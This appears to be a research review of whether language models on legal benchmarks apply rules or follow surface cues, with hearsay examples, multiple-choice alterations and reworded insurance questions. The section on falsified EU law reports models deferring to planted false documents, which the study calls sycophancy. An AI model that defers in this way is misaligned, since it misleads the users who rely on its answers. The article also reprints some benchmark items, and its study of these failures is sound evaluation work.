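# Surface Matching and Rule-Based Reasoning in Language Models: What High Scores in Law and Other Expert Domains Show

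## Why a correct answer does not show how it was reached

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can answer questions in ordinary prose. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. A model's score is the share of questions on which it gives the answer the key counts as correct, called the gold answer. Many of the questions come from law and medicine, because both professions already use written exams.

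A score measures only how often a model's answers match the answer key. A model may reach the correct answer by rule application, which means identifying the governing rule, checking each of its conditions against the facts, and drawing the result. It may also do so by surface matching, which means choosing an answer because it resembles familiar text, without applying the rule that decides the case. Surface matching relies on surface cues, which are words, phrases, formats or familiar fact patterns that tend to go with an answer but do not make it correct. Surface matching does no harm while new questions resemble old ones, but it can produce a wrong answer when a client's case looks ordinary and contains one unusual fact.

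### A hearsay question in two versions

American courts generally exclude hearsay from trials. Rule 801(c) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, reprinted in U.S. Courts' *The Hearsay Rule*, defines hearsay as a statement that the speaker does not make while testifying at the current trial or hearing, and that a party offers "to prove the truth of the matter asserted". Hearsay therefore requires a statement, made outside the courtroom, whose use in the case depends on its being true.

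*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a large collection of legal test questions, includes this example. In a dispute over whether a car's brakes were faulty, Amy testifies that she heard Arthur say he suspected a problem with the car. Her testimony is hearsay because Arthur spoke out of court and his remark helps to prove a fault only if he was right.

Now change the issue. Suppose everyone accepts that the brakes failed, and the parties dispute whether the driver had any warning. Amy testifies that she heard Arthur tell the driver that something was wrong with the car. The party calling Amy needs the remark only for its effect on the listener: a driver who hears such a thing has had a warning, whether or not Arthur knew anything about brakes. The last condition fails, so the remark is not hearsay. (Arthur himself does not testify in either version. Separate provisions cover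 the earlier statements of a witness who does, and the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) amended those with effect from December 1, leaving the definition alone.)

Both versions contain the surface cue "someone said something out of court," which suggests the answer "hearsay." That answer agrees with the rule in the first version but conflicts with it in the second. This edit is an answer-changing change, meaning a change to the facts or the rule that should alter the correct answer.

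Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the cue and the rule give the same answer on 90 of them and conflict on the other 10. A model that follows only the cue gets the 90 right and scores 90%. A model that applies the rule but errs on a tenth of each kind of question also scores 90%. On the 10 questions where the cue and the rule conflict, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 90%.

Models in between are just as well hidden. Let *a* be the share of questions on which cue and rule agree, *e* the error rate when a model applies the rule, and *m* the share of questions that it answers from the cue instead. If *m* and *e* are the same for both sorts of question, then

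- score on the whole test = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × (1 − *e*)
- score on the conflicting questions = (1 − *m*) × (1 − *e*)

With *a* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.1, the first line equals 0.9 for every value of *m*. The second falls from 0.9 to 0 as *m* rises from 0 to 1. A model that uses the cue half the time would score 90% overall and 45% on the conflicting questions.

To tell whether a model applied the rule or followed a surface cue, researchers try to build questions on which the two give different answers. They alter the answer options, the wording or the facts, or test with rare and invented rules. Such tests can mislead because the rule is often harder to apply when the cue points to the wrong answer. For example, deciding what purpose a remark serves takes more thought than noticing that someone made it. A middling score on these questions may therefore come from following the cue or from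 difficulty applying the rule. Guessing on yes-or-no questions yields 50%, so only a score well below that is evidence that the model followed the cue.

### Statute, precedent and the lawyers' four steps

Legal rules come mainly from statutes, which legislatures enact, and precedents, which are earlier court decisions that later courts must follow when similar facts arise. Lawyers call this duty to follow precedent *stare decisis*. Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022), in the short paper that launched LegalBench, note that precedent carries more weight in common law systems such as the American one than in the civil law systems common in Europe. Rules also vary by jurisdiction, so the right answer in California may be wrong in New York.

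American lawyers often describe reasoning from facts to an outcome as issue, rule, application and conclusion, or IRAC. The 2022 paper illustrates the scheme with an invented company, BusinessMart, which sells most of its goods in Texas, has its headquarters in California and keeps a factory in Florida. The issue is where the company has its "principal place of business", which helps determine whether a federal court may hear a suit against it. The rule, from the Supreme Court case *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, is that the phrase means the place from which the senior officers direct the corporation. To apply the rule, a lawyer notes that the chief executive and the board are senior officers and that they work in California. The conclusion is that the company's principal place of business is in California.

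The example has its own surface cue. A reader who did not know *Hertz* might well say that a company selling mostly in Texas has its principal place of business there, because that is what the phrase suggests in everyday English. If the headquarters were also in Texas, the answer would be correct, and someone grading only the conclusion could not tell that the reader did not know the case.

Grading the steps separately shows that models do better on some than on others. In their first trials, on five models from 2022, Guha, Ho and colleagues found that even when a model did well at stating the outcome, it almost always did significantly worse at explaining how the rule led to that outcome.

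### LegalBench

The full benchmark followed in 2023. Lawyers and computer scientists assembled 162 tasks from 36 sources and sorted them into six types of legal reasoning. One issue-spotting task is to decide whether a post on a legal advice forum raises a question about public benefits. Rule-recall tasks require stating the law itself, such as the four requirements for certifying a class action. Rule-conclusion tasks require an outcome, such as whether the Uniform Commercial Code or the common law governs a contract in which Alice sells Bob her bike for $50. Rule-application tasks use the same facts but require an explanation. The other two types involve interpreting legal texts and understanding legal arguments.

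The mix of task types affects what a score means. Interpretation accounts for 119 of the 162 tasks, and many of these involve identifying the type of clause in a contract passage. In total, 112 tasks have only two possible answers. Guha and colleagues left out questions on which reasonable lawyers might differ. They also tested each step of IRAC separately, whereas in a law exam each step builds on the last.

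For rule application, someone with legal training marked each explanation twice, once for freedom from error and once for analysis, meaning an actual inference from the facts. "The contract is governed by the code because the code governs it" would pass the first and fail the second. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, averaged 78.0% on outcomes but only 44.2% for analysis. Its successor, GPT-4, averaged 89.9% and 79.7%. The quality of an explanation does not prove whether the model reached its answer by surface matching. Whether even a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that newer models write before answering, shows what determined the answer is a separate question. But the gap between GPT-3.5's scores is wide enough that its 78.0% cannot be read as the rate at which it could explain to a lawyer why its answer was right.

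The hearsay task comes closer to the test that the arithmetic shows is needed, because its makers grouped the questions by the condition each one tests. The table compares their results with the answers of an imaginary model that says "hearsay" whenever someone spoke outside court and "not hearsay" otherwise.

| Evidence | Questions | Answer from the cue | Gold answer | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
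|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken out of court, offered for its truth | 29 | Hearsay | Hearsay | 97% | 97% |
| Conduct that asserts nothing | 19 | Not hearsay | Not hearsay | 100% | 100% |
| Statement made in court | 14 | Not hearsay | Not hearsay | 57% | 93% |
| Writing or gesture that asserts something | 12 | Not hearsay | Hearsay | 33% | 75% |
| Out-of-court statement offered for another purpose | 20 | Hearsay | Not hearsay | 25% | 45% |

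The imaginary model gets 62 of the 94 questions right (66%), and GPT-3.5 got 64. On the 32 questions where cue and rule conflict, GPT-3.5 got 9, well below chance. The cue cannot fully explain GPT-3.5's errors, because the model also missed 6 of the 14 in-court statements, which the cue gets right. Perhaps any report of someone saying something was enough for it to answer "hearsay". GPT-4 got 78 questions right overall and 18 of the 32. Its 45% in the last row is 9 of 20 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 66%. Guha and colleagues say the groups are too small for rigorous statistics, but a single hearsay score would have hidden the differences between groups.

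Those models are now out of date. On Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard (2026), updated on October 13, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 leads with 88.56%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 88.51% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 88.30%. GPT-3.5 scores 64.37%. Small gaps between the leaders mean little, because scores depend on how the tester runs the benchmark. The Chinese model Kimi K3 scores 86.21% on this leaderboard but 83.3% in *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model built for legal and other professional work.

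We also can't tell from an overall score of 88% how a model would do on the warning about the brakes. If every task has equal weight, the 20 questions in the last row of the table contribute about 0.13 percentage points to the average, so a model could get them all wrong and keep its rank. The tasks have also been public for years, so a model's training data may include the test questions or close copies of them, a problem known as contamination. Guha and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in 2023.

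Another limitation, which Lou and Shin (2026) point out in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, is that legal benchmarks present facts a lawyer has already put in order, with the irrelevant ones removed. Someone representing themselves in an eviction case tells a long story, leaves out facts that matter and may have the law wrong. Lou and Shin argue that benchmark scores are an upper bound on how well a model will perform for such users. The hearsay questions support their argument, because each opens by naming the issue in dispute, and finding that issue is much of the work in a real case.

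### Is matching a kind of reasoning?

The argument so far treats surface matching and rule application as alternatives. A serious objection is that solving a new problem by recognizing that it has the same form as an old one is a legitimate way to reason. Lawyers reason this way when they work from precedent.

Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) state the objection in a testable form in *Beyond Memorization*. They describe a broad strategy, pattern-based reasoning, in which a model recognises a problem as a variant of a familiar template and applies the template's solution. Memorisation is the extreme case, in which the model has seen the exact problem before.

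Gabay and colleagues used a family of logic puzzles, the best known of which is *Muddy Children*. Several children can see one another's foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one forehead is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether each child knows their own state. A child who sees no other muddy forehead knows at once that their own is muddy; the others must learn from who has answered and who has not. The researchers changed the puzzles in two ways. They moved them into new settings, such as gymnasts waiting to hear who has reached a final, while keeping the logic fixed. This is an answer-preserving change, an edit that should not alter the correct answer. Separately, they changed who could see whom. In the classic version, everyone sees everyone else, and a short formula gives the answer. In the altered version, each participant sees a random selection of the others,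 and the solver has to track which possibilities each participant has not yet ruled out.

Most of the models in the main analysis handled the new settings as long as the classic viewing arrangement was kept. With the random arrangement, accuracy fell sharply for all of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gabay and colleagues infer that the earlier success came from recognising a familiar structure, since a model working from first principles would follow the same procedure in both versions. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the random version is also more laborious, as they concede, and a solver with the right method can make mistakes in a long calculation. The experiment does show that a model's accuracy can hold up when the story changes and still depend on the underlying structure, so "matching" can refer to resemblance in structure as well as in surface details.

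That result does not fit neatly into the sharper categories in *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers. The guide defines memorisation as near-exact retrieval of text a model has already seen, which typically works only when the wording changes little. It separates both memorisation and comprehension from reasoning proper. Applying the muddy-children formula to gymnasts is more than retrieval, but whether it counts as reasoning proper depends on where one draws the line.

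Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, treat pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning as ends of a single scale. On their account, a language model reasons step by step when each token it writes (a word or piece of a word) depends on only a little of the text before it, and moves towards pattern recognition as each token depends on more of that text. They trained a small model to solve equations. Training it to write out the current equation after every operation gave higher accuracy from fewer examples than training it on working that never included the current equation. The latter did no better than training the model to answer with no working at all.

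They then disturbed the working by giving each step a one-in-five chance that a random operation, such as adding 5 to both sides, would replace the model's own. The model that wrote out every equation finished with 333 correct answers, and the model that wrote out none finished with 473. The more methodical model was more fragile because an error in one line carried into the next. The disturbances changed the working rather than the question, and the model was tiny by current standards, but the result is still evidence against the common practice of treating any drop in accuracy after a disturbance as proof of surface matching.

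The continuum objection succeeds against the idea that every answer comes from one of two separate mechanisms, but it is much weaker against the hearsay test. A lawyer who compares the brake case with an earlier one is also matching, but on the purpose for which a party offers the remark, because the rule makes that purpose decisive. We can test whether a model's answer changes when the purpose changes, and stays the same when only the make of the car changes, without first settling what reasoning is. The quantity *m* in the arithmetic was also already a matter of degree.

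### Theorems and test scores

Models can clearly reason in some domains. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Rubinstein (2026) writes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof was "found with Anthropic's Claude". It is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several checking programs had accepted the proof.

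No earlier text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to copy. Claude may well have found many of the steps by their likeness to steps in other proofs, but this does not affect whether the theorem is true, since the checkers examined each step. The answer key for a yes-or-no question about hearsay covers only the final answer, which a coin flip would get right half the time, and not the reasoning that led to it. Success in mathematics therefore does not show how a model reached its answers in law. Researchers have to work out what a score shows separately for each domain, using questions on which the surface cue and the rule give different answers.

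## Altered answer options and memorised cases

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but because the right answer is on the page, a model can score in ways it couldn't if it had to write its own answer. Blind guessing among four options scores 25% on average. A model that can rule out two options and guesses between the others averages 50%, without knowing why the right answer is right. A model may also be able to pick out the right option because it looks different from the others.

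*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reprints a law question from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The question asks for the criteria for statehood under the 1933 Montevideo Convention. The gold answer lists a government, a permanent population, a defined territory and the ability to conduct relations with other states. The wrong options refer to peacefulness, recognition by most other nations, and indissoluble borders. The gold answer is the longest and most detailed of the four, so someone who had never heard of the convention might well pick it. A student of international law would pick it too, even without seeing the question, because the four criteria are famous.

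Researchers look for such shortcuts by altering what the model sees. They hide the question and show only the options, so a model that needs the question should have to guess. They replace the right option with "none of these is correct", so the model has no familiar answer to recognise. They ask for the three wrong options instead of the right one, which takes the same knowledge. They also change the labels or the order of the options, which should make no difference.

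### Answering without the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models the answer options from three sets of multiple-choice questions without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer, by as much as 33 percentage points. They found no evidence that memorisation alone explained these results. The appeal of each option on its own did not fully explain them either, so the models may have been comparing the options with one another.

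Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with 12 newer models and read some of their reasoning traces. In one example of surface matching, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle", and picked the engine, saying that the other things belonged in a kitchen. This happened to be the right answer to the unseen question, which was about reactions that give off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle. Other traces recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, or tried to work out the missing question. On grade-school science items, these guesses at the question matched the original in 83% of the cases where the model answered correctly and 9% of those where it did not. A trace may not show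 what determined the answer, and the researchers treat theirs as soft evidence.

Success from the options alone therefore shows that the options contain enough information to choose the right answer. It does not show that the model used a shallow cue, since the student of international law would also succeed. It also does not show what the model does when it can read the question.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) addresses that last point more directly, because it leaves the question in place. It takes five questions about one passage, puts all 20 options into a single list, and has the model match each question to an answer. A model that recognises the right answers should score as well as before, but one that relied on eliminating weak options now has many more to eliminate, including the right answers to the other questions. On a reading test, Gemini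 3.8 Flash's score fell by 3 percentage points and that of the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B fell by 24. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell by 7.5 points. Elimination seems to account for a modest part of a strong model's score and a large part of a weak one's.

### Law and medicine under the same changes

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to law, with medicine as a comparison. The study has four axes. Knowledge recall is the model's accuracy without help. Knowledge grounding is its accuracy when given reliable reference text. Knowledge confidence is its accuracy when the researchers have subtly falsified that text. Format perturbation covers changes to the answer options and the task.

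They tested seven models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, Qwen-3 4B and 8B, Ministral-3 14B and Llama-3.1 8B. (20B means 20 billion parameters, a measure of a model's size.) All are well behind today's best models, and they ran the Google and OpenAI models at low reasoning effort.

The tests of format changes used six MMLU subjects, three in law (Professional Law, Jurisprudence and International Law) and three in medicine (Professional Medicine, Anatomy and Clinical Knowledge). The table gives average accuracy without reference text, in per cent.

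| Version of the question | Gemini 2.5 Flash, law | GPT-OSS 120B, law | Gemini 2.5 Flash, medicine | GPT-OSS 120B, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.3 | 77.6 | 91.7 | 90.1 |
| Roman numerals as labels | 88.5 | 71.3 | 90.8 | 84.4 |
| No labels | 86.1 | 72.7 | 89.7 | 86.0 |
| Right answer always last | 88.0 | 80.6 | 91.7 | 90.1 |
| Pick the three wrong options | 83.1 | 74.6 | 85.3 | 89.3 |
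| "None is correct" is right | 51.8 | 46.4 | 62.7 | 70.7 |
| Options without the question | 65.4 | 59.8 | 52.2 | 48.3 |

Changing the answer labels or order hardly affects Gemini's scores, though GPT-OSS 120B loses about six points when Roman numerals replace the letters. The two large drops are in the last two rows. On law, both models score higher without the question than when no listed answer is right, while on medicine they score lower. Molfetta and colleagues call this a "Clever Hans" effect, after the horse that seemed to do sums but was reading its questioner's posture, and consider it "definitive evidence of artifact exploitation over genuine deduction".

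Results were not uniform within either law or medicine. In Jurisprudence, Gemini did slightly better under "none is correct" (59.3%) than from the options alone (57.4%), and in Clinical Knowledge it did slightly worse (54.9% against 57.5%). International Law, the source of the Montevideo question, also raises the law average a good deal. Gemini scored 84.3% there from the options alone, against 54.6% in Professional Law and 47.2% in Professional Medicine. Gemini's law average rises by 21.9 points, to 87.3%, when it sees the question, so the options cannot explain the whole score even if every option-only success came from a cue.

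The study also offers an index of reliance on option cues. Let *I* be accuracy at picking the wrong options and *N* accuracy when "none is correct" is right, each averaged over the recall, grounding and confidence tasks. Then

- index = (*I* − *N*) / (1 − *N*), or 0 if *N* is the larger

For GPT-OSS 120B on law, *I* is 61.8% and *N* is 56.5%, so the index is 0.053 / 0.435, or about 0.12. The index is based on the idea that a model that can sort the listed options but cannot tell when all of them are wrong must be relying on how the options look.

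That does not follow, because a model that knows every rule but never chooses "none" would have an *I* of 1 and an *N* of 0, and so the highest possible index, without using any cues. The formula also leaves out the options-only results, which are the most direct evidence about cues. When the formula is applied to the recall figures in the table, the index is not consistently higher for law than for medicine. Gemini gets 0.65 on law and 0.61 on medicine, while GPT-OSS 120B gets 0.53 on law and 0.63 on medicine.

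### Why models miss "none is correct"

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaces the right option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the others" and presents this as a general way to tell reasoning from memorisation. Other researchers have since tried it on medical exam questions. The rationale is that a model cannot recognise an answer that is not there, so it has to reject each of the other options. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on MMLU fell from 66% to 9% in the paper's tests, well below the 25% or so expected from guessing, which means the model was avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest this happens because exam writers often include "none of the others" but seldom make it the right answer. Models built to reason lost much less accuracy, with OpenAI's o3-mini falling from 89% to 65%.

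People also do worse when "none of the above" is the correct answer. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which this lowered students' average score from 61.4% to 41.8%. The 28 models they tested dropped from 73.8% to 35.0%. They then trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on its own answers to questions in this format. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none" was correct, fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when "none" was a wrong option, and barely changed on ordinary questions. The training had mostly made the model more likely to choose "none", which suggests that the original 28.5% was not a measure of its knowledge or reasoning.

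Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* that a model may also take its task to be choosing the best available option. If so, telling it plainly to abstain when no option is valid should reduce wrong choices, and *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) found that it does. The main analysis uses only mathematics questions that a model had answered correctly in every repeated run, which largely rules out ignorance as an explanation. The researchers deleted the right option and let the model abstain. Gemini 3.0 Flash still picked a wrong option 31.2% of the time when told only that wrong choices would lose marks, but 9.1% of the time when told to abstain if no option was valid. With the latter instruction, GPT-5 picked a wrong option 10.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4%.

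Those remaining errors are the best evidence in this group that models sometimes fail to check an option against what they have learned. If a model has solved the problem and its solution is not among the options, there are no grounds for choosing a different answer. But the error rates are far smaller than the falls in the MMLU experiments, and they come from mathematics, where a solver can compute the answer before looking at the options.

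The format also affects how often a model answers questions that have no right option. When Eltahir and colleagues deleted the right answers from their pooled lists and allowed "none" only in the instructions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the unanswerable questions. It answered 24% of the same questions in ordinary multiple choice, which listed "none of these" among the options.

A further difficulty in law is that removing the best answer may leave another defensible one. Tam and colleagues give an MMLU question on the meaning of "armed attack" in Article 51 of the UN Charter. The gold answer is "all high intensity instances of armed force". Without it, "terrorist attacks" becomes a reasonable choice but would be marked wrong. A question about a party's strongest argument has the same defect, because one of the remaining arguments is always the strongest. Tam and colleagues, using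 GPT-4o for most of the sorting, judged only about 57% of humanities questions, on average across subjects, suitable for the substitution. Molfetta and colleagues describe no such screening of their law questions, so unsuitable questions probably account for part of Gemini's fall to 51.8%.

The same paper also suggests that models are not always unable to reject every option, since one could do so when it had a text to check the answers against. On questions about European Union law, with the relevant documents supplied, GPT-OSS 120B correctly chose "none" 94.8% of the time. These were different questions from the MMLU ones, and "none" may have stood out because it was short and the options averaged 28 words.

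### When the supplied law is false

The study's other main contribution is this set of 1,127 EU questions, which Molfetta and colleagues built from EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database. Each question concerns a pair of acts, one of which repeals, corrects, completes, extends or otherwise affects the other. The questions cover 880 pairs of acts, dated from 1953 to 2025, and are divided equally among seven kinds of relation. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, and three other language models, rather than lawyers, audited a sample of 100.

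One question asks which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983. A new regulation had replaced the rules for saithe but left an older one in force for herring, so the right answer names a different regulation for each fish. To falsify the documents, Gemini 3 Flash added the word "UNIFORM" to the new regulation's title, inserted a clause applying it to all fishing voyages, and moved the herring provisions to where a reader would be less likely to connect them. The altered text supports the wrong option that the new regulation governs both fish. The researchers warned the models that details in the documents might be "incomplete or misleading".

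The next table shows accuracy in per cent. The medical questions are exam questions from the MedQA dataset and come with explanatory passages that another model wrote.

| Model | EU law, no text | Genuine text | Falsified text | MedQA, no text | Supporting text | Falsified text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 18.9 |
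| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 80.7 | 82.9 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 |

GPT-OSS 120B falls from 92.5% with the genuine documents to 13.4% with the falsified ones. Molfetta and colleagues call this sycophancy, meaning that a model defers to what someone presents over what is true, and they consider it most severe in law. The results for the two OpenAI models fit the claim about law, but those for the other five do not fit it well, because four scored lower on falsified medicine than on falsified law and Gemini's scores collapsed in both.

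Whether these models failed depends on their task. If it was to say what EU law provided in 1983, they failed badly. GPT-OSS 120B had answered 62.6% of the questions correctly with no documents, so on at least 49 of every 100 questions it switched from a right answer (some of them lucky) to a wrong one. But if the task was to apply the law as supplied, a model that reads a clause covering all fishing voyages and concludes that it covers herring has succeeded. Rewriting the clause changed the correct answer under the supplied text, but the answer key stayed the same. A model that only matched familiar wording would have been less affected. Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy fell least when the text was false, and it was also the worst at using genuine text.

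Scores well below 25% suggest that the false documents were steering the models towards particular wrong options, as their author intended. I don't think this entirely excuses the models, because the researchers had told them to watch for misleading details, and traces of the genuine rule sometimes survived, like the displaced herring provisions. GPT-OSS 20B also fell to 35.7% when only a fifth of the passages were false. But the models had no way to establish which text was authentic. They could not look up the regulation, as a lawyer with doubts would, and had to rely on memory. Even Gemini, the best of them, got three in ten questions wrong from memory.

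### Memory of decided cases

Contamination also lets a model answer correctly without applying a rule. Sánchez Salido and colleagues looked for signs of it by comparing MMLU, which is public, with unpublished Spanish university entrance questions. When "none of the others" became the right answer, models lost on average 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private questions. The larger loss on MMLU fits contamination, but the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty. The comparison between languages supports their case less, because the loss on MMLU was slightly larger in Spanish translation, which models are less likely to have memorised, than in the original English.

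Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, tested more directly whether models had memorised court decisions. When American judges cite an earlier case, they often add a short summary in brackets, beginning with "holding that". The CaseHOLD benchmark removes this summary from passages in real opinions and offers five candidates to replace it. Its test set has 5,314 questions. Because the opinions are public, the original sentence may well be in a model's training data, and the model might link a famous case name to its holding without following the argument.

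Arvin had GPT-4o mini rewrite each passage with invented names and citations, while keeping the facts, the legal discussion and the sentence structure. In one passage, *Harmon v. OKI Systems* became *Taylor v. XYZ Corp.*, with a new volume, page, year and court. The median passage changed by 91 characters, roughly a tenth of its length. Arvin left the five answer options unchanged.

GPT-4o achieved a macro F1 score of 0.744 on the original passages and 0.728 on the altered ones. Macro F1 combines two kinds of error and averages the results over the five answer positions, with 1 as a perfect score. The model gave the same answer to both versions 88% of the time. If it had been recalling holdings by case name, its score should have dropped much further, so this result is some evidence against memorisation.

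Arvin calls the result inconclusive, and it does not rule out other kinds of memorisation. Nine tenths of each passage stayed the same, including quotations and statute section numbers, as did the wording of the right answer. A contamination quiz, which asks a model to pick out an item's original wording from close paraphrases, would test for memorisation more directly, and researchers have tried one on tax questions. Invented names should not alter which holding fits, yet 12% of answers changed. Arvin reports no repeat run on unaltered passages that would show how many of those changes were random variation.

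The experiment was also not designed to detect whether models match wording in a passage to wording in the answer options. In one question that all eight of Arvin's models answered correctly, the passage describes Coast Guard searches "on the high seas", and only the correct option mentions the high seas. Changing the case names would not remove this overlap.

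## Reworded questions, irrelevant facts and planted contradictions

Arvin's invented case names did not change the correct answer, and many other experiments rely on alterations of this kind. Researchers reword a question, reorder the facts or add a legally irrelevant fact, and count how often the model's answer changes.

Giving the same answer to a reworded question is, by itself, weak evidence of rule-based reasoning. A model that always answers "hearsay" would do so, and so would one that relies only on whether someone spoke out of court, as long as the rewording keeps that fact. Both models would fail if the correct answer changed, for example because Amy's testimony about the car was offered for a new purpose. A good test therefore needs both changes that preserve the correct answer and changes that alter it.

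Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, apply this two-sided logic to Chinese criminal law. The irrelevant changes in their test include the defendant's wealth, the publicity around the trial and an emotional retelling of the facts. The material ones include turning an intentional act into a negligent one and altering the facts so that a theft becomes a fraud. They define two scores:

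- invariance = the share of answer-preserving changes after which the model's answer stays the same
- change alignment = the share of answer-changing changes after which the model's answer is different

On yes-or-no questions, a model that never changes its answer gets 100% for invariance and 0% for change alignment. One that guesses at random gets about 50% on each, and one that applies the rule without error gets 100% on both. The formula for change alignment counts any change of answer as a success, so a model that moves from theft to robbery still gets credit when the new facts amount to fraud. Chen, Cai and colleagues also score whether the new statute is the right one. They report that existing models reacted systematically to irrelevant details and often confused neighbouring statutes.

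The method became widely known through school mathematics. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned grade-school word problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. In a harder version, they also added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. The added remarks lowered one small model's accuracy by more than 60 percentage points, but lowered that of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by fewer than 20. These results are a poor guide to current models, which prove previously unproved theorems. Legal researchers still use the method, for instance by adding irrelevant facts to bankruptcy problems and paraphrasing tax cases.

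### One insurance dispute in nine wordings

In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a U.S. federal appeals judge, asked a language model for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The case was about whether a contractor's insurance covered claims over an in-ground trampoline. American judges often read the words of a contract or statute as ordinary speakers would, and Newsom thought that models trained on so much everyday text might help find that meaning.

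Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, tested how consistently models answer such questions when they are reworded. They used 138 short scenarios based on real insurance contracts. In one, Steve's policy covers car accessories "while in or on the car", and a minor accident damages the GPS unit inside. An earlier study had collected about 30 human judgments on each scenario. People often disagreed, so there is no agreed answer to score against, but the test doesn't need one because a model's verdict should stay the same however the question is worded.

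The researchers asked about each scenario in nine ways. In some wordings, they asked whether the policyholder was covered, or whether the policyholder was not covered. In others, they asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement to that effect, or offered two lettered options in one order or the other. They tested fifteen models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In 2,061 of the 2,070 pairs of model and scenario, at least one wording produced a different verdict from the rest.

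That figure overstates how erratic the better models were, because it counts a model as inconsistent on a scenario if even one of its nine verdicts differs. The table shows how many of the 138 scenarios had each model reaching its more common verdict in five of the nine wordings, in six, and so on up to nine. The top row shows what coin flips would produce on average. The two Llama models had extra training to follow instructions.

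| Source of the verdicts | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 68 | 45 | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 1B | 129 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 70B | 25 | 33 | 78 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 9 | 57 | 63 | 5 |

GPT-4 reached the same verdict in at least seven of the nine wordings on 125 of the 138 scenarios. Llama 1B was less consistent than coin flips would be, probably because it favoured one answer word regardless of the question. A model that always answers "yes" or "A" would give five verdicts of "covered" and four of "not covered" on every scenario, and Llama 1B's results were very close to that. On the plain yes-or-no wording, six of the 15 models gave the same verdict for at least 127 of the scenarios, and Purushothama and colleagues compare these models to stopped clocks.

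Four of the nine wordings account for about two thirds of the minority verdicts, and three of those four involve disagreement or a negated statement. In one, the model is asked whether it disagrees that John is not covered, a question many people would have to read twice. Without those four wordings, the verdicts were unanimous in about a third of cases, up from less than 1%. Much of the inconsistency therefore comes from difficulty understanding the question and need not reflect uncertainty about the word "landscaping". It would still matter in court, because a lawyer could keep rewording the question until the model gave the answer they wanted.

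The models' agreement with people was moderate at best. When asked the plain yes-or-no question, GPT-4 leaned more strongly towards "covered" on scenarios where more people had said "covered", with an R² of 0.60. (R² is the share of variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation to another accounts for.) No other combination of model and wording did better. After the researchers used the human answers to choose the best cut-off, GPT-4's leanings matched the human majority on 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

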